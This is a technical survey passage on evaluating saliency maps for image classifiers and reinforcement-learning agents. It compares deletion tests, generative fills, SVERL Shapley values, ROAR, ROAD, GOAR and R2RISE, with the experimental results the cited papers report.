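The main weakness of a generative fill is that it can bring back the evidence it was supposed to remove. Suppose again that an agent moves right with probability 0.88 when the ball is on the right and 0.12 when it is on the left, and that the agent looks only at the ball. Suppose also that the paddle's position reveals the ball's side 90% of the time. A good generative model will learn this and redraw a hidden ball on the correct side in 90% of its samples. The average output is then

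$$0.9 \times 0.88 + 0.1 \times 0.12 = 0.80$$

so hiding the ball lowers the output by only 0.08, although the agent relied on nothing else. If the model draws only its single best guess, the output does not fall at all. A frame stack makes this worse: unless the mask covers the ball in all four frames, a good model can put it back almost exactly where it was. A better generator therefore makes the frames more realistic but may also make the test less sensitive.

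Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) raise other objections in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*. A redrawn image can look plausible to a person and still lie outside the network's training distribution. Generating the images is slow, and the explanation depends on what the generative model happened to draw.

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, tested regeneration with unusually careful controls. Their detectors score how abnormal each moment of a surveillance video is. The input is not pixels but features, lists of numbers that a separate network computes from the video. The procedure has three steps:

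1. A network turns the features into a graph of the people or objects present, their actions and the outcomes of those actions, then encodes the graph as a list of numbers.
2. The program adds noise to the original features. A diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, cleans them up again under the guidance of the graph, either complete or with some parts missing.
3. The unchanged detector scores both versions. The drop in its performance measures how much it depended on the missing parts.

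As a control, they removed the same number of random parts. They also varied whether training had pushed the results for different graphs apart. These are the losses for six detectors, in points on a 100-point scale that measures how well a detector ranks abnormal moments above normal ones:

| Training to separate the graphs | Outcomes and the events leading to them removed | Same number of random parts removed |
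|---|---|---|
| In the graph encoder only | 4.2 to 6.8 | −1.5 to 1.1 |
| In the encoder and the generator | −2.1 to 42.8 | 9.6 to 42.5 |
| In neither | 0.2 to 2.2 | 0.3 to 1.0 |

In the first row, random removal changed the features about as much as targeted removal but hardly affected the detectors. This is strong evidence that the size of the change did not cause the loss. In the second row, the generator had learned to produce the contrast the test was meant to measure, and it reacted strongly to any graph it had not seen in training. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev conclude that the generator should learn only to reconstruct its input.

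In the last row, which omits the training that singles out the outcomes, removing them had no more effect than removing random parts. The successful version is therefore not a neutral test, because its encoder had already learned to treat outcomes as important.

Their results also show that the original evidence can survive regeneration. When the diffusion model ran without any graph, performance changed by at most 0.15 points, because the model started from a noisy copy of the original features and could recover most of what it needed. Removing the outcomes lowered performance by 0.4 to 1.1 points with light noise and by 10.8 to 19.4 points with heavy noise. A tester who regenerates game frames this way would therefore have to report the noise level, just as they would have to report the choice of fill.

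### Averaging over the frames that fit what is visible

A single redrawn frame is only one guess about what was hidden. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, instead average the agent's output over every situation that fits the visible features. Their framework is called SVERL. If $s_C$ is the visible part of situation $s$, the agent's policy with the rest hidden is

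$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\, \pi(a \mid s')$$

where $p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)$ is how often the agent is in situation $s'$ among all the situations it visits that match $s_C$. The network only ever processes complete, real inputs. For a deletion curve, this average is exactly the term $\bar f_k$ that separated lost information from the effect of the fill, so the whole drop would come from lost information.

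SVERL uses these averages to compute Shapley values for three targets. Behavior is the probability of an action. Prediction is an estimate of the return, averaged over the matching situations. Outcome is the return the agent actually gets if it acts on the visible features alone whenever it is in situation $s$ and plays normally everywhere else.

One of their grid worlds shows why the targets need separate explanations. It has four cells in a square, with the goal above the top row. Each move costs 1 and reaching the goal earns 10, so the return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top row. The best move is always north. The features are the agent's coordinates $x$ and $y$, and the agent is in the bottom-left cell:

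| Coordinates known | Probability of north | Predicted return | Return achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8.5 | 8 |
| $x$ only | 1 | 8.5 | 8 |
| $y$ only | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Revealing $y$ lowers the predicted return by 0.5 whether or not $x$ is already revealed, so $y$ has a Shapley value of −0.5 for prediction. Its Shapley value is 0 for both behavior and outcome, because the agent goes north and earns 8 regardless of what is revealed.

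In tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, every position leads to a draw, so no square gets any credit for prediction. The opponent's two marks that the agent has to block still get the most credit for outcome.

Averaging over matching situations has the same weakness as a good generative fill. It can give credit to a feature that the agent ignores but that is correlated with one it uses. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a car that passes two road signs. One points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the other points left and gives 2 miles. The car follows only the arrows, but either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the sign, so hiding just one of them does not change the averaged policy. The arrow and the distance therefore each get a credit of 0.25 for the right turn, which reflects the correlation in the data rather than the car's policy.

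#### From small games to pixels

Exact computation is practical only for small problems. The largest example from Beechey and colleagues is a 4-by-4 Minesweeper board with 16 features and about 175,000 states. The amount of computation doubles with every added feature, because Shapley values require an average for every possible set of visible features. Exact computation is therefore far from feasible for an Atari agent with 28,224 input numbers.

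A deletion curve follows a single order of removal, so with 84 steps it needs only 84 averages per state. Each average is difficult to compute, however. After ten steps of 84 pixels, about 88% of the frame is still visible, and probably no other recorded frame matches all of those pixels exactly. The average would then contain only the original frame, and the curve would stay flat regardless of which pixels the map ranked first. To avoid this, a tester could accept approximate matches or train a model to estimate which frames fit the visible pixels.

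Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network to estimate the averages directly. It receives a state in which a special value marks the hidden features, and it learns to predict the agent's output for the complete state by minimizing

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s, C)\big)^2\right]$$

over many states, actions and sets of visible features $C$. Several states can look the same once some features are hidden, so the network cannot predict each output exactly. The prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, which is the quantity SVERL needs. The original agent does not change.

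The method was checked on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, where exact values could be computed. The mean squared errors were below 0.01. For a probability, a mean squared error of 0.01 means being off by about 0.1, which is large compared with the gaps of one or two percentage points between many saliency methods. Averaging over states would cancel some of this error only if it is not systematic.

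In larger versions of the game, with 24 to 36 features, training took about 1.1 to 1.3 million updates and did not slow down as the game grew. The largest version has at least 280 billion states, so its results can't be checked against exact values. A variant of the method replaces the trained average with one randomly drawn matching state, which halves the total training time, but with pixels the main difficulty is finding a matching state. Beechey and Şimşek note that in high-dimensional settings, an agent's recorded experience covers the possible states only sparsely.

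Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, apply Shapley values to agents for Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner. A convolutional network first compresses each frame stack into 16 numbers, and the Shapley values measure how much each of these numbers, rather than each pixel, contributes to the agent's choice. This reduces the number of possible feature sets to 65,536, but nobody knows what the 16 numbers represent, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. An explanation such as "feature 13 was above 0.81" does not reveal whether the agent was looking at a ghost or at the score.

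*ReShap* also trained simple decision trees on the 16 numbers to imitate the agents. In RoadRunner, the trees earned 98.9% of the DQN's return and 102.7% of the PPO agent's. The 16 numbers therefore contain enough information to play almost equally well, but this result does not test the Shapley values. The A2C agents chose the same action in every recorded state of both games, so there was no choice to explain. *ReShap* does not solve the main problem for pixel-level deletion curves, because each of the 16 numbers can depend on a large part of the screen.

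### Discounting the output on abnormal frames

The last approach keeps the ordinary gray fill and corrects the network's output afterward. Qiu and colleagues start from the observation that image classifiers can be very confident about images unlike any they were trained on. They therefore estimate an inlier score for each masked image, which measures how normal it looks, and multiply the class probability by this score. For the image after $k$ steps, the inlier score is

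$$\lambda_k = \frac{m_k - m_{\text{gray}}}{m_{\text{intact}} - m_{\text{gray}}}$$

where $m_k$ is the highest similarity between the image's features and those typical of any class, and $m_{\text{gray}}$ and $m_{\text{intact}}$ are the same quantity for the fully gray and the intact image. Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 1 count as 1. Qiu and colleagues use the inlier score to improve the maps from RISE, LIME and occlusion, and they propose a corrected deletion test, Deletion+, based on the same idea. They prefer a continuous score to discarding abnormal images because any cut-off would be hard to choose and would treat all the images on one side of it alike.

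In deletion tests, where lower values are better, multiplying the action probability by the frame's inlier score can favor maps that produce strange frames. Suppose two maps both leave the probability of the chosen action at 0.8 after a certain step. The first map's deletions form a compact region, and the masked frame has an inlier score of 0.9. The second map's deletions are scattered across the screen, and its frame has a score of 0.3. The corrected values are 0.72 and 0.24, so the second map looks much better even though the agent's output was the same. In insertion tests, where higher values are better, the same correction would penalize the second map.

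The detector's mistakes also enter the score directly. If the inlier score is wrong by $e_k$ at step $k$ and the uncorrected output is $h_k$, a plain average over the $K$ steps is wrong by

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k\, e_k$$

If the output is 0.8 and the detector scores every frame 0.2 too low, the AUC falls by 0.16. This would not change the ranking of the maps if the error were the same for all of them, but the error may well differ between compact and scattered holes. Zhang and colleagues' detectors sometimes failed to distinguish ordinary frames from screens of another game, so errors of this size are plausible for agents.

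The formula does not transfer easily to games. It gives the fully gray image a score of 0 and the intact image a score of 1, but an emptied Breakout frame can look familiar to the agent. An agent also has no object classes, and if a tester measured similarity to frames typical of each action instead, a normal frame in which the agent had no clear preference might look abnormal. Multiplying a Q-value by the inlier score pulls it toward zero, which has no special meaning in most games and would make a position with a negative value look better.

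Plotting the inlier score beside the curve seems safer than multiplying the two. Readers could then see at which steps the frames become abnormal, and detector errors would not change the AUC.

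## Remove-and-retrain and what it measures

The remedies described so far leave the network unchanged and try to make its inputs less strange. Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, keeps the strange inputs and trains a new network on them so that they become familiar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR for image classifiers, and most of the evidence about it comes from photographs.

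### How ROAR works

1. Train a classifier on the original images. Use it to make a saliency map for every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
2. In every image, replace the top-ranked share of the pixels, say 50%, with the dataset's mean color.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture, from random starting weights, on the masked training images. Measure its accuracy on the masked test images.
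4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for other shares, training several networks for each because accuracy varies with the starting weights.
5. Do the same with a random ranking.

A saliency method does well if accuracy falls quickly and falls faster than it does with the random ranking. ROAR produces one accuracy value for the whole dataset at each step, so unlike a deletion curve, it cannot be used to evaluate the saliency map for a single image.

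Retraining is useful because a network treats gray pixels as uninformative only if it has learned to. The retrained network sees gray pixels in the same amounts and places during training and testing, so it can learn to ignore them. If it still performs badly, the remaining pixels probably lack the information it needs.

### A test with a known answer

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which 4 are informative. The label depends on a hidden number $z$:

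$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0$$

Here $\eta$ is noise that all the features share, and $\epsilon$ is separate noise for each feature. The vectors $a$ and $d$ are fixed, and only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero. A linear model fitted by least squares predicts the label.

They then removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone, which was 75% of the features.

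This shows that retraining can expose a ranking that is wrong about the data. But the original model did use the 12 "uninformative" features. Least squares gives feature $i$ a weight proportional to

$$a_i - d_i\,\frac{a \cdot d}{\|d\|^2 + 0.01}$$

which is generally not zero even when $a_i$ is. The model uses those features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. Removing them really does break the model, and the test without retraining measured this correctly. The retrained model learns to cancel the noise with the four informative features alone. Even in this simple case, then, the two tests answer different questions.

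### The image experiments

The main experiments used ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). Hooker and colleagues tested 18 saliency methods and variants, removing 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels. They also ran the reverse test, keep-and-retrain, in which only the top-ranked pixels stay visible. Together, the two tests required 540 modified datasets, and they trained five copies of ResNet-50 on each, or 2,700 networks in all.

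Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.5% after retraining on the modified images. Most of the drop without retraining therefore occurred because the network had not been trained on such images. The result also shows how redundant photographs are, since a network can classify most of them from a random tenth of their pixels.

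These are some of the ImageNet accuracies after retraining, in percent. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients from noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the unsquared gradients.

| Ranking | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
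| Random | 69.1 | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Edge detector | 71.6 | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Plain gradients | 71.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 41.6 | 11.1 | 63.3 |
| VarGrad | 39.2 | 10.4 | 53.4 |

In the removal test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking on any of the three datasets, except that guided backpropagation led by less than two points when 10% of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, mostly did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than the random ranking.

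### A new network can use other evidence

Suppose a classifier recognizes horses by a watermark that appears on every horse photograph. A faithful map marks the watermark. When the tester removes the watermark and retrains, the new network learns to recognize the horse instead, and accuracy hardly changes. ROAR then gives a poor score to a map that correctly showed what the original network relied on.

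Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one and that its accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. They expect a sudden drop at some later step to reveal the redundancy. But this requires the map to rank all the redundant features highly, and a faithful map need not mark features that the original network ignored.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, found an extreme case on CIFAR-10. With three methods (integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP), accuracy did not drop until about 70% of the pixels had been removed. They conclude that these methods fail to identify the contributing features. That may be true, but the curve would look the same if the maps had marked the right pixels and the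 new networks had learned to classify the images from the rest.

*GANMEX* (2020) points out that because ROAR measures a series of retrained models, it indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, not of one model.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identify a more specific distortion, which they call the sign issue. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so it removes those with strongly negative scores last. These pixels count against the predicted class, but they can still be very informative.

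For example, a dataset might contain 100 photographs of wolves, 90 with visible pointed ears, and 100 of dogs, 20 with visible pointed ears. The ears are evidence for "wolf", so they get high scores in the wolf photographs and are removed, but they get negative scores in the dog photographs and stay. Before removal, 20 of the 110 animals with visible pointed ears were dogs. Afterward, every animal whose pointed ears are still visible is a dog, and the retrained network can learn that pointed ears mean "dog".

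Hooker and colleagues' own results fit this account. When they squared the scores before ranking, so that strongly negative pixels also counted as important, the three basic methods went from no better than random to slightly better. With squaring alone, these methods still performed far worse than VarGrad, so the sign issue explains only part of the gap.

### Keeping the top pixels instead

Cai and colleagues prefer keep-and-retrain because a map only has to highlight enough evidence to support the right answer. To do well on ROAR, it has to highlight all the evidence relevant to the task, including evidence the network never used. The watermark map would pass keep-and-retrain, since the watermark alone is enough to identify a horse.

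In Cai and colleagues' experiments on three small image datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random on ROAR with 90% of the pixels removed, and their order changed between datasets. In the keep tests, integrated gradients always came first. Cai and colleagues count this in favor of the keep tests, because theory predicts that integrated gradients should do best. But the tests are meant to check such predictions. When integrated gradients later did no better than random on a transformer, Cai and colleagues attributed the failure to the saliency method, not the test.

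They also propose keeping the original network and fine-tuning only its last layer on the masked images. This leaves the feature-extracting layers unchanged, so the result is better evidence about the original network than the result of full retraining.

Hooker and colleagues had found keep-and-retrain less useful because most methods scored within a narrow range. On ImageNet, integrated gradients gave accuracy above the random baseline both when only the top 10% of pixels remained (70.4%) and when only the bottom 10% did (68.2%). A ranking from most to least useful should do better than random when the top pixels remain and worse when the bottom pixels remain. The sign issue may explain this result, since the bottom 10% are the most negative pixels, or the network may learn something from the pattern of missing pixels.

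### The shape of the mask can reveal the answer

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives a striking example of such leakage. The L2X method trains two networks together: a selector that chooses which pixels to show and a predictor that classifies the image from those pixels. On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while showing the predictor only one pixel per image. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the position of the chosen pixel, since the brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits.

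Jethani and colleagues point out that ROAR's retrained network could learn such a code too. Their alternative, EVAL-X, is a separate classifier trained on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden. These random masks contain no code, so the classifier cannot learn one. EVAL-X scored 11.4% on L2X's single pixels, about chance level.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, show that ordinary saliency maps leak as well. In their simplest example, the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so removal leaves a gray hole on the same side, and the retrained network can read the answer from the hole. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked image, the information that $x'$ carries about the class is

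$$I(x';C) = \underbrace{I(C;x' \mid M)}_{\text{from the visible pixels}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{from the mask}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{from the mask, but hidden by the fill}}$$

If the two sides are equally likely, the mask carries one bit of information about the class, and the visible pixels add none once the object is removed. A gray fill makes the hole obvious, so the last term is zero and the image contains the whole bit. If the fill made the hole impossible to detect, the last term would be one bit and the image would contain no information about the class.

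To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the best masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. The leak worsens a saliency method's score in ROAR, probably more for maps that trace an object's outline than for vague ones, and improves the score in keep-and-retrain.

#### ROAD: a fill that hides the mask

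Their remedy, remove-and-debias or ROAD, replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors:

$$x_{i,j} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{4 direct}} x + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{4 diagonal}} x$$

A missing pixel's neighbors may be missing too, so the program sets up one equation for each missing pixel and solves them together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognize pixels that are exact averages of their neighbors. A detector that could identify mean-colored pixels almost without error was much less accurate at identifying pixels filled in this way.

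The new fill made the results more consistent. With the mean color, the ranking of eight saliency methods when the most important pixels were removed first had a correlation of −0.01 with their ranking when the least important were removed first. The new fill raised this correlation to 0.61. It also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first.

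Rong and colleagues conclude that testers can skip retraining. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one saliency method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. Because ROAD doesn't retrain, it also tests the original network rather than a retrained replacement, which removes the main objection to ROAR.

However, agreement between the two versions does not prove that either is right. Neighboring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so the averages largely restore an isolated missing pixel but leave the middle of a large hole blurred. A map that marks scattered pixels therefore removes less information than one that marks a compact region of the same size.

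### Why blurring a map improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this preference for compact regions directly. They processed saliency maps with simple filters that never see the image or the network. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, such a filter cannot add information about the network. If $A$ is the original map, $\tilde A$ the filtered one, $X$ the image and $Z$ the network and saliency method that produced the map, then

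$$I(Z;\tilde A \mid X) \leq I(Z;A \mid X)$$

Filtering the attribution map usually improved its scores. In 81 comparisons across three datasets, blurring the map lowered ROAR accuracy in 76, and taking the maximum over small neighborhoods lowered it in 74. For ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76.

They also construct an example with two pixels, each of which is 0 or 1 at random. The label equals the first pixel. A saliency map marks whichever pixel the model is supposed to rely on, and removing the marked pixel leaves an average accuracy of 75%. If a filter then changes every map to mark the first pixel, accuracy falls to 50%. This is a better ROAR score, although the maps now mark only the pixel that determines the label and no longer contain any information about the model.

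The results with real maps are less conclusive than the theorem suggests. Blurring might improve a noisy map in the same way that averaging several noisy measurements often improves an estimate, even though neither adds information. The inequality limits how much information a map contains, but not how well the order of its scores reflects that information.

A comparison between two random rankings avoids this ambiguity. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. With half of each image removed, accuracy after retraining was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62% and 5%. Neither ranking uses information about the network, so the difference must come from the shape of the removed area.

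This casts doubt on the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others spread their removals more widely. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) likewise attributes one method's weaker result to its grainy maps, which leave parts of each feature for the retrained network to use. A compact map can therefore beat scattered random pixels too easily, so the random control should shuffle whole patches, as it should for a deletion curve. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside their ROAR scores.

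### Shifting the image instead of removing pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing pixels at all. A pixel keeps all its information until it is removed, so a network can classify well as long as a few informative pixels remain. The result also depends on how the data are represented. If two classes differ in brightness across many pixels, the tester has to remove all of those pixels to erase the difference, but if a single number recorded that brightness, removing that number would be enough.

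GOAR treats the saliency map as a direction and works as follows:

1. Subtract the map from the image, which shifts all the pixels at once by amounts that depend on their scores.
2. Add some noise and let a diffusion model clean up the result, so that it looks like real data again.
3. Retrain on the shifted images. As the shift grows, count every image that the network has misclassified at any point.

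The cleaning step is necessary because subtracting the map leaves a pattern that reveals the class, much as the shape of a mask does. Without this step, every saliency method did worse than random.

In one test, Park and colleagues drew 64-dimensional points from two classes that differ equally in every dimension. They added increasing amounts of noise to a correct map. GOAR scores got worse as the noise increased, but ROAR and ROAD scores did not change. ROAR's unchanged scores are correct for a test of pixel rankings, however, because all 64 dimensions are equally important and no order is better than another. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable if the goal is to rank individual pixels.

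Their results on tabular data are more damaging to ROAR. They used simple models whose true feature weights are known and checked whether methods that found the right features also scored well. On Adult, an income dataset, the correlation was 0.97 for GOAR and −0.75 for ROAR, so ROAR tended to give worse methods higher scores. Each correlation covers only a handful of methods, but ROAR's was negative on all three datasets.

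GOAR still retrains the network, so it tests a different model from the one being explained. It also needs a diffusion model, which may remove too little of the pattern or restore some of the evidence. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad consistently did best in its tests on real data. The design may partly explain this, since subtracting a gradient efficiently moves an image toward another class.

### What a ROAR score does show

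Researchers continue to use ROAR despite these problems. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as more rigorous than standard perturbation tests and reports that its method reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 30% with half of the pixels removed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls ROAR computationally demanding but "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria" because it explicitly controls for distribution shift. This defense is correct but limited. Few other tests control for distribution shift, and without that control a test can be badly misleading, as the fall to 0.5% accuracy on randomly masked images shows.

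ROAR controls for distribution shift, but it measures how much information about the task a new network can still extract once the top-ranked pixels are gone, not whether the ranking is faithful to the original network. If accuracy falls much further than it does when random regions of similar shape are removed, the top-ranked pixels carried information that the rest of the image could not replace. The random rectangles show that even a large fall does not prove that the original network used those pixels.

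This is useful for finding out which parts of the data matter for a task, but much less useful for finding out whether a particular network relies on a shortcut. The watermark map fails ROAR because the photographs contain better evidence than the network was using, which is the problem the map should have helped to find.

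## Retraining an agent: designs, cost and cheaper substitutes

ROAR needs a fixed set of training images to mask, but a reinforcement learning agent collects its own frames as it plays. A tester could train a new agent to play from masked frames only, or record the original agent's play, mask the recorded frames and train a new network to imitate the original agent's actions. No published study appears to have tested saliency maps by removing an agent's top-ranked pixels and retraining it, so the evidence comes from related experiments.

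### Learning the game from masked frames

When a new agent learns the game itself, the original agent stays frozen and only makes saliency maps. Each time step of training goes as follows:

1. The game produces the true frame stack, and the frozen agent's map ranks the pixels.
2. The program replaces the top-ranked share, say 10%, with the fill.
3. The new agent, which started from random weights, sees only the masked stack. It chooses an action, collects the reward and learns from it as usual.

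After training, the tester measures the new agent's return in the same masked game. This return shows how well an agent can learn to play without the top-ranked pixels. The tester then repeats the procedure with other shares of masked pixels, other saliency methods and a random ranking.

The new agent starts by playing almost at random, so it reaches positions that the original agent has rarely seen since its own early training. The original's outputs there may be badly wrong, and maps that explain wrong outputs are of little use. This mismatch can persist as the new agent improves. If the original Breakout agent always tunnels through the left of the wall and the new one tunnels through the right, the frozen original keeps making maps for positions it would never reach.

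The new agent may also find another strategy. In Pong, an agent that cannot see the ball could learn to rely entirely on the opponent's paddle, which Blüml and colleagues' agent already used as a cue. It might still score well, even if the original agent mostly watched the ball and its map correctly marked the ball. A retrained classifier can also use other evidence, but an agent can change which situations it gets into as well. In Seaquest, an agent that cannot see its oxygen bar could surface at regular intervals.

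The masks can leak information as well. A gray hole over the ball shows where the ball is, so if the map marks the ball in every frame, the new agent learns to play with a gray ball. In Breakout, a black fill hides the ball because it looks like empty field, but it leaves a visible hole in the wall of bricks. ROAD's fill, which averages neighboring pixels, would also hide the ball as long as the mask covers all of it.

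A subtler leak comes from the frozen agent, which sees the intact frame. Its map usually explains the action it would take, so if maps for "left" and "right" look different, the new agent can learn to infer that action from the shape of the masked region. In the L2X example of Jethani and colleagues, one pixel was enough to encode ten digits, and most Atari games have fewer than ten useful moves. Random masks are an unfair control because they contain no such hints. Masks that the same method made for unrelated frames would be better, since they have a realistic size and shape but reveal nothing about the current frame. The tester could also train an agent that sees only the masks, and if it plays well, the leak is serious.

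### The closest pixel-level experiment

Shi and colleagues compared agents that had access only to the pixels their maps marked as important, which is keep-and-retrain rather than remove-and-retrain. These are the average returns over five training runs:

| Game | SSINet | Greydanus and colleagues' method | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
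| Space Invaders | 740 | 563 | 298 |

SSINet's lead is large, but the comparison includes neither random masks nor agents trained on full frames. Shi and colleagues also do not say whether the three kinds of mask left equal areas of the screen visible, and a method that hides less has an advantage.

*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reprints these numbers beside results for its own method, so it is not an independent replication. It describes them as the returns of a policy that receives only masked frames and does not mention retraining. If that description is accurate, the numbers come from a closed-loop test.

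An agent retrained on only the marked pixels can also play well when the map omits something important. Suppose a Seaquest map never marks the oxygen bar, but marks the surface when oxygen is low and the enemies when it is not. The retrained agent could infer the oxygen level from which region is visible and play well without the bar. Jethani and colleagues prove that training a mask-maker and a predictor together favors leaving out features that only determine which other features matter. In their artificial datasets, L2X selected such a feature in only 24% to 62% of cases, although it mattered in all of them.

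### Imitating the original agent

Imitation provides the fixed dataset that ROAR needs. The tester records perhaps 50,000 frame stacks from the original agent's play, along with the action it chose each time, and computes the maps once. A new network then learns to predict those actions from the masked stacks. The tester measures how often it predicts the original agent's action on masked stacks from other episodes.

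Every frame comes from the original agent's play, so the maps keep their usual meaning and the new network cannot learn a different strategy. It can still use different evidence to predict the same moves. For example, if the paddle's position predicts the next move, the network may learn to use the paddle even though the original agent relied on the ball. High agreement between the network and the original agent therefore does not prove that the removed pixels were unimportant to the original agent.

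Agreement also needs a baseline. If the original agent chooses one action in 60% of frames, a network with no input can reach 60% agreement by always predicting that action. Predicting the original agent's action probabilities or Q-values would be more informative, because confusing two nearly equal actions would then add little to the error.

The leak is more direct here because the network has to predict the action that the map explains. Averaging the maps for all the actions before masking would make the chosen action harder to infer from the mask, but the test would no longer evaluate the map for that action.

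The imitator could also play the masked game and be scored by its return, but its mistakes would then take it to unfamiliar states. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* shows that return and agreement can lead to different conclusions about the same feature. It explains a Duckietown driving agent with two kinds of mask. Masks trained to preserve the agent's actions marked all three lane lines, while masks trained to preserve its reward mostly marked the right one. Removing the middle line from the road barely changed the agent's return, but removing the right line reduced it sharply.

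The paper concludes that attention to the middle line is redundant. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain the reward, but if the line slightly changes the agent's steering, a faithful map of its actions should mark it. As further evidence, the paper reports that the action-preserving masks still marked the line for an agent trained on roads without one, and says this agent could not have been using it. This is less convincing, because a network can respond to something it never saw in training, especially a yellow line that resembles the white ones. Agreement is the better measure of faithfulness to the agent's choices.

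### R2RISE: retraining on selected frames

The nearest published case of the full procedure is R2RISE, which combines RISE with ROAR. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use it in *Explaining Imitation Learning Through Frames* to find which demonstration frames matter most for training an imitator, hiding whole frames rather than pixels.

A PPO agent first recorded 20 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each in BeamRider, Breakout and Space Invaders. The experimenters blanked out the score and similar displays, because imitators can wrongly learn to rely on them. R2RISE treats the whole set of demonstrations as one picture, 20 rows high and 1,000 frames wide, and divides it into 2,000 blocks of ten consecutive frames. It then works as follows:

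1. Hide a random 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the blocks.
2. Train a new imitator from scratch on the rest.
3. Let the imitator play 20 episodes and record its average return.
4. Repeat with other random masks, then score each block by the returns of the imitators that saw it.

With $N$ masks, the score of block $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi_i)\, m_i(\lambda)$$

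where $m_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if mask $i$ left the block visible and 0 otherwise, $R(\pi_i)$ is the average return of the imitator trained with that mask, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average share of visible blocks. An earlier version of the paper, *Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames* (2023), specifies 100 masks for each of five random seeds and five removal levels. That makes 2,500 training runs for each kind of imitator in each game.

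The experiments used three kinds of imitator. Behavioral cloning learns to map frames directly to the expert's actions. GAIL trains the imitator against a second network that learns to distinguish the imitator's play from the expert's. BCO infers the expert's actions from pairs of neighboring frames, because its demonstrations don't include them.

To check that frames differ in importance, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues first trained each imitator with ten random masks that all hid the same amount of data. The table gives the lowest and highest average returns, with the return for training on all the data in parentheses:

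| Player | BeamRider | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO expert | 735 | 34.7 | 680 |
| Behavioral cloning | 573–732 (1,884) | 4.2–25.8 (15.6) | 331–530 (487) |
| GAIL | 290–441 (388) | 3.3–6.8 (8.1) | 276–441 (362) |
| BCO | 88–710 (598) | 2.9–13.4 (16.8) | 60–460 (203) |

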